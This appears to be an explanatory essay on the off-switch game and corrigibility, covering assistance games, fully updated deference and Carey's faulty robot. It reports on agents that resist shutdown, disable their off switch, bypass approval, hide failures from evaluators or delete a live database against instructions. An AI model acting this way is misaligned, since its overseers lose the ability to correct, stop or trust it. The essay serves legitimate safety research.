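The program's decision depends on its estimate of how often she errs. If it wrongly puts ε at 0.45, it calculates the value of waiting as 1.5 and swaps the ticket without asking, even if she never makes mistakes.

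In the paper, people are noisily rational, so they make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With β = 1 in the earlier choice formula, a person judging an action worth 1 or −1 errs 27% of the time, so the robot stops waiting once it is more than 73% confident. If the action is worth 10 or −10, the person errs about once in 22,000 decisions, so the robot keeps waiting until it is almost certain.

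That is reassuring only if real people are this careful about serious matters. The paper's own counterexample is that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

For a robot whose belief about the action's worth is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the paper derives an exact formula:

gain from waiting = σ² × (average responsiveness) − |μ| × P(she overrules the robot's best guess).

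Responsiveness is how quickly the probability that she approves an action rises with the action's value. The first term is what the robot gains because her approval depends on that value, and the second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random.

### What doubt costs

In the paper's simulations, the human got the most value when the robot's uncertainty matched the evidence it had, so the formula is not a reason to make the robot as uncertain as possible. Extra doubt made the robot more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance, since a robot with too much doubt is too inefficient to help anyone.

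The game also assumes that paying attention takes the human no effort. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) note in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that the main results depend on this assumption. At 99% confidence, even a perfect answer gains the booking program only 0.1. If the traveller's effort in reading the proposal outweighs that gain, the program should go ahead without asking.

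### Obedience falls as the agent learns

The booking program won't stay at 60%, because it learns from every decision the traveller makes. Each decision gives it less reason to wait for the next one. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studied this in a repeated game. In each round the human orders one of several actions, and the robot either obeys or does what it thinks she would prefer.

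"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the human never makes mistakes. If she does make mistakes, the robot serves her preferences better by sometimes disobeying. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, the robot became less obedient over time until it followed her orders only when they were right. Less rational humans gained more from a disobedient robot in the end, but the robot took longer to learn their preferences.

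This result assumes that the robot's model is correct. Suppose a program scores flights only by price, with a single weight that may be positive or negative, and the choices cost $100, $200 and $300. The traveller tells the program to book the $200 flight because it leaves from a nearer airport. No weight on price makes the $200 flight the best choice, so the program will never book it, however often she asks.

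Milli and colleagues found that the robot was less obedient than it should be when its model lacked features like this, and more obedient when the model included irrelevant extra ones. They conclude that designers should err towards models with too many features.

Whether the robot obeys also depends on how it estimates θ. A robot that ignores its prior and uses the θ under which her orders are most probable obeys her first order whenever any robot that acts on an estimate of θ would. So if such a robot is about to disobey a first order, its list of features is probably incomplete, and it can defer to her instead.

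### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation, because a robot with another source might disable its switch, learn from that source and then decide for itself.

Suppose the booking program could read ten years of the traveller's email and would then misjudge the swap only 1% of the time, while she misjudges it 5% of the time. Waiting for her is worth 5.5, while disabling the switch, reading the email and then deciding is worth 10 × (0.6 − 0.01) = 5.9. The program is still only 60% confident, but it no longer has a reason to wait for her because it can read the email after disabling the switch.

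The article *updated deference* turns this into a general objection, the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the objection as a reply from MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to the Berkeley research centre led by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*.

So far the traveller is better off, with 5.9 instead of 5.5. The danger is that the agent may be learning something slightly different from what people want. Astral Codex Ten describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour but isn't sure which colour that is. It has a good reason to ask, but no answer would persuade it to stop making paperclips. Once it knew the colour, it would have the same reasons to resist being switched off as an AI that had wanted blue paperclips from the start. It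 would also have a reason to stop anyone from changing what it was trying to learn.

The article argues that giving the agent a doubt it can never resolve would also fail. If people's behaviour reveals what they want, the agent can learn it by watching them. If their behaviour reveals nothing, neither does their use of the off switch, so the agent has no reason to respect it. An agent that cannot reduce its doubt any further averages over the remaining possibilities and pursues the average as if it were a fixed goal.

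The article concedes that the problem would go away if designers could write a prior that reliably led the agent to what people really want, because the agent's eventual confidence would then be justified. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether designers can write such a prior and how safe the agent would be if they got it slightly wrong.

### When the agent's model is wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a single wrong sign can be enough to make a robot resist correction. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, a programming error turns the minus into a plus, so the robot believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

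The faulty robot is just as unsure about θ as a working one. But it rates the risky action higher under both values of θ, so nothing the human can tell it about θ will change its choice. In the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, the human loses 50. Even with the best possible outcome in every other case, her average result is 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05.

Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty robot thinks stopping is worth 0 and carrying on is worth at least 2. If the designers hard-code the robot to stop on command, the human can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it starts the risky one. This is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But if the robot can reach the risky outcome by a route where the command doesn't work, the faulty robot takes it.

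Carey also tried rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown. If the reward is large, even a robot that works correctly shuts down and does nothing useful. If the reward exactly equals what the robot would otherwise expect to receive, the robot is indifferent, and even the smallest advantage from avoiding the command will lead it to do so.

Checking the model against the human's behaviour can also miss an error. Milli and colleagues proposed a robot that obeys for a trial period and starts acting independently only if its model has predicted the human's orders accurately. In Carey's counterexample, the robot treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The human always orders the good one, so the robot's predictions look perfect, but after the trial it performs the bad one every time.

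Carey's invented probabilities illustrate that doubt protects people only from mistakes the agent has allowed for, though they can't tell us how common such errors are. *Human Control* (2023) lists four conditions that together guarantee that an agent in an assistance game shuts down when it should. Two are that the human never requests shutdown unnecessarily and that the agent knows what the human has observed. Either would be hard to guarantee outside a model.

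*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two further reasons why an agent might not defer. First, it might not value learning. The theorem that free information never hurts applies to an agent that maximises expected value and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and a trained system may do neither. Second, even an agent that values learning might not be certain that it would learn people's actual preferences.

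### Three replies

Milli and colleagues recommend giving the agent a richer model of preferences. A program that allows for airports, seats and reasons it has no name for will be surprised less often and overrule people less often. Carey answers that no agent can reason about every possible set of values, so designers will have to use approximations, any of which could leave out what matters.

Another option is to stop the agent from ever becoming too sure. If the booking program always assigned a 5% chance to having misunderstood the traveller, it would keep waiting for her as long as she erred less than 5% of the time. But it would also have to believe that she would notice the misunderstanding when it couldn't. According to *updated deference*, the agent would have to believe that its conclusion will be wrong even after it has considered all the evidence, including people's attempt to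 switch it off.

The article compares this to a puzzle called Death in Damascus, in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a man that he will die in whichever of two cities he chooses. Some decision theories can represent that situation, but the article offers no working design based on them.

The remaining reply is to make the agent defer regardless of how unsure it is. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes two older methods. Designers can adjust the agent's reward so that it is indifferent to shutdown, or build an agent that acts as if shutdown will never happen and so has no reason to prevent it. Carey prefers a small, separate module that detects shutdown commands and overrides the rest of the system, with code simple enough to verify. The agent must also have no incentive to remove the module, which nobody knew how to guarantee.

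Deference can also come from training. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an agent chooses between acting alone and asking for oversight, and the off-switch game is a special case. The agent asks because of the rewards it has learned, not because it is unsure what people want. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a similar proposal by Christiano, in which training rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown. This plausibly makes willingness to accept correction a stable trait.

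A rule that the agent must always wait for the person does harm when the agent is right and the person is wrong. Suppose the program is 99% confident and the traveller errs 5% of the time. Acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.4, so the rule loses 0.4. But if the program should have been only 60% confident, acting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 5.5, so the rule gains 3.5. The rule is therefore worth having if more than about one in ten of these confident judgements is misplaced in this way. A well-calibrated agent would gain nothing from the rule, but designers want an off switch because the agent may not be well calibrated.

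A rule that an agent must accept shutdown requests also needs limits, because otherwise the car would have to obey the toddler. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) therefore requires an agent to accept these requests only in specified circumstances. It also drops Elliott Thornley's requirement that the agent never try to cause a shutdown request, because an agent that is about to cause a catastrophe should perhaps encourage people to stop it.

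### When the agent sees something the human does not

So far the human has known everything relevant about the action, but Garber and colleagues give each side some information that the other lacks. In their main example, an agent helps a woman delete files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system. The agent has code that works on only one version, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

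| Her system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks permission, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average result of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the agent instead runs the 1.0 code without asking and asks only about the 2.0 code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4, and no other pair of policies does as well. The agent therefore runs the 1.0 code without asking her, even though she is perfectly rational and they want exactly the same thing.

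The agent's silence is useful here because it asks only when it has the 2.0 code, so its asking tells her which code it has. If it could tell her this directly, she could make the right decision every time, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that the agent can always defer if it can tell her everything it has observed, or if she already knows it. If the agent instead knows everything she knows, it never needs to defer.

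Giving the human more information can make the agent defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the agent should always ask if the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If she sees the whole number, the best plan is for the agent to run one type of code without asking. The average result then rises from 1 to 4/3, compared with 7/6 if the agent always asked. Letting the agent send more messages can also make it defer less, if it still can't tell the human everything.

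These agents bypass people only when doing so benefits those people, so the examples aren't failures in themselves. But this behavior makes oversight harder. An observer who sees an agent skip the approval step can't tell whether it has a good reason she doesn't know about or a wrong idea of what she wants. When the human ignores what the agent's questions imply, as many people would, giving her more information can make the joint result worse. The agent could then have an incentive to keep her less informed.

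### What the one-round result proves about correction

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call their block-building robot "corrigible", the usual word for an agent that accepts correction. They mean that the human can get the robot to build either shape, wide or tall, with a single signal, whatever the robot believed beforehand.

This is useful, but it is different from accepting shutdown. Their theorem, described earlier, proves only that the two players' strategies are optimal, and it doesn't include an off switch. The theorem works because one signal makes the robot certain of the goal, and the argument that the robot is corrigible comes from that same property.

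That certainty is awkward if doubt is meant to keep the robot open to correction. Under Bayes' rule, a robot that assigns probability 1 to the wide shape can never revise that belief. If the human had put her block in the wrong place, nothing she did afterwards would persuade the robot that she wanted the tall shape. If she were only nearly rational, the robot would be nearly certain, and she could still correct it with enough further evidence. This hardly matters in the example, because the robot's next block completes the shape, but it would matter in a longer task.

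### Is misalignment only missing information?

In an assistance game, telling the robot what people want is always enough to correct it, because the robot's reward is defined as the human's reward and the only thing it doesn't know is θ, the human's preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues claimed in their paper on assistance games that misalignment comes entirely from this information asymmetry. If that were true of all agents, telling them what people want would always be enough to correct them too, but this has to be tested for agents outside assistance games.

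Carey's faulty robot fails the test because it will still choose the risky action even if the human tells it the true value of θ. The robot has no way to receive information about the wrong sign, so if we also counted that error as missing information, the claim would no longer be about what communication can fix.

Training can separate knowledge from behaviour in another way. In the software example from the previous section, an agent might learn from the trusting evaluator's instructions that she hates hidden failures, but her scores would still reward it for hiding them. It would then have no reason to act on what it knows. The original argument assumes that anyone who can write down the correct reward function can make the agent pursue it. Developers of language models instead adjust a network until its outputs score well, which doesn't guarantee that the network will pursue what the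 score was meant to measure.

In two experiments described earlier, the untrained Gemma model made poor use of an accurate description of the traveller's tastes, and a model in the camping negotiations often didn't act on its own correct beliefs. More information about preferences would not have fixed either problem. But both look like a lack of skill, so they don't show that a model understood what people wanted and pursued something else.

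A model that breaks an explicit instruction is stronger evidence, because it was told what to do. Even then, it may have lacked information. Suppose a coding agent is told not to touch a company's live database, and it deletes a table there. It may have lost track of the instruction during a long task, mistaken the live database for a test copy, or thought the user would make an exception. Or it may have had all the relevant information and deleted the table because training had rewarded finishing tasks more reliably than obeying limits.

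The developer can distinguish these explanations by rerunning the task from just before the deletion, adding a reminder of the order, a clear label on the database and a statement that there are no exceptions. If the agent then stops, it probably lacked information or had failed to use it. If it still deletes the table, missing information is no longer a good explanation.
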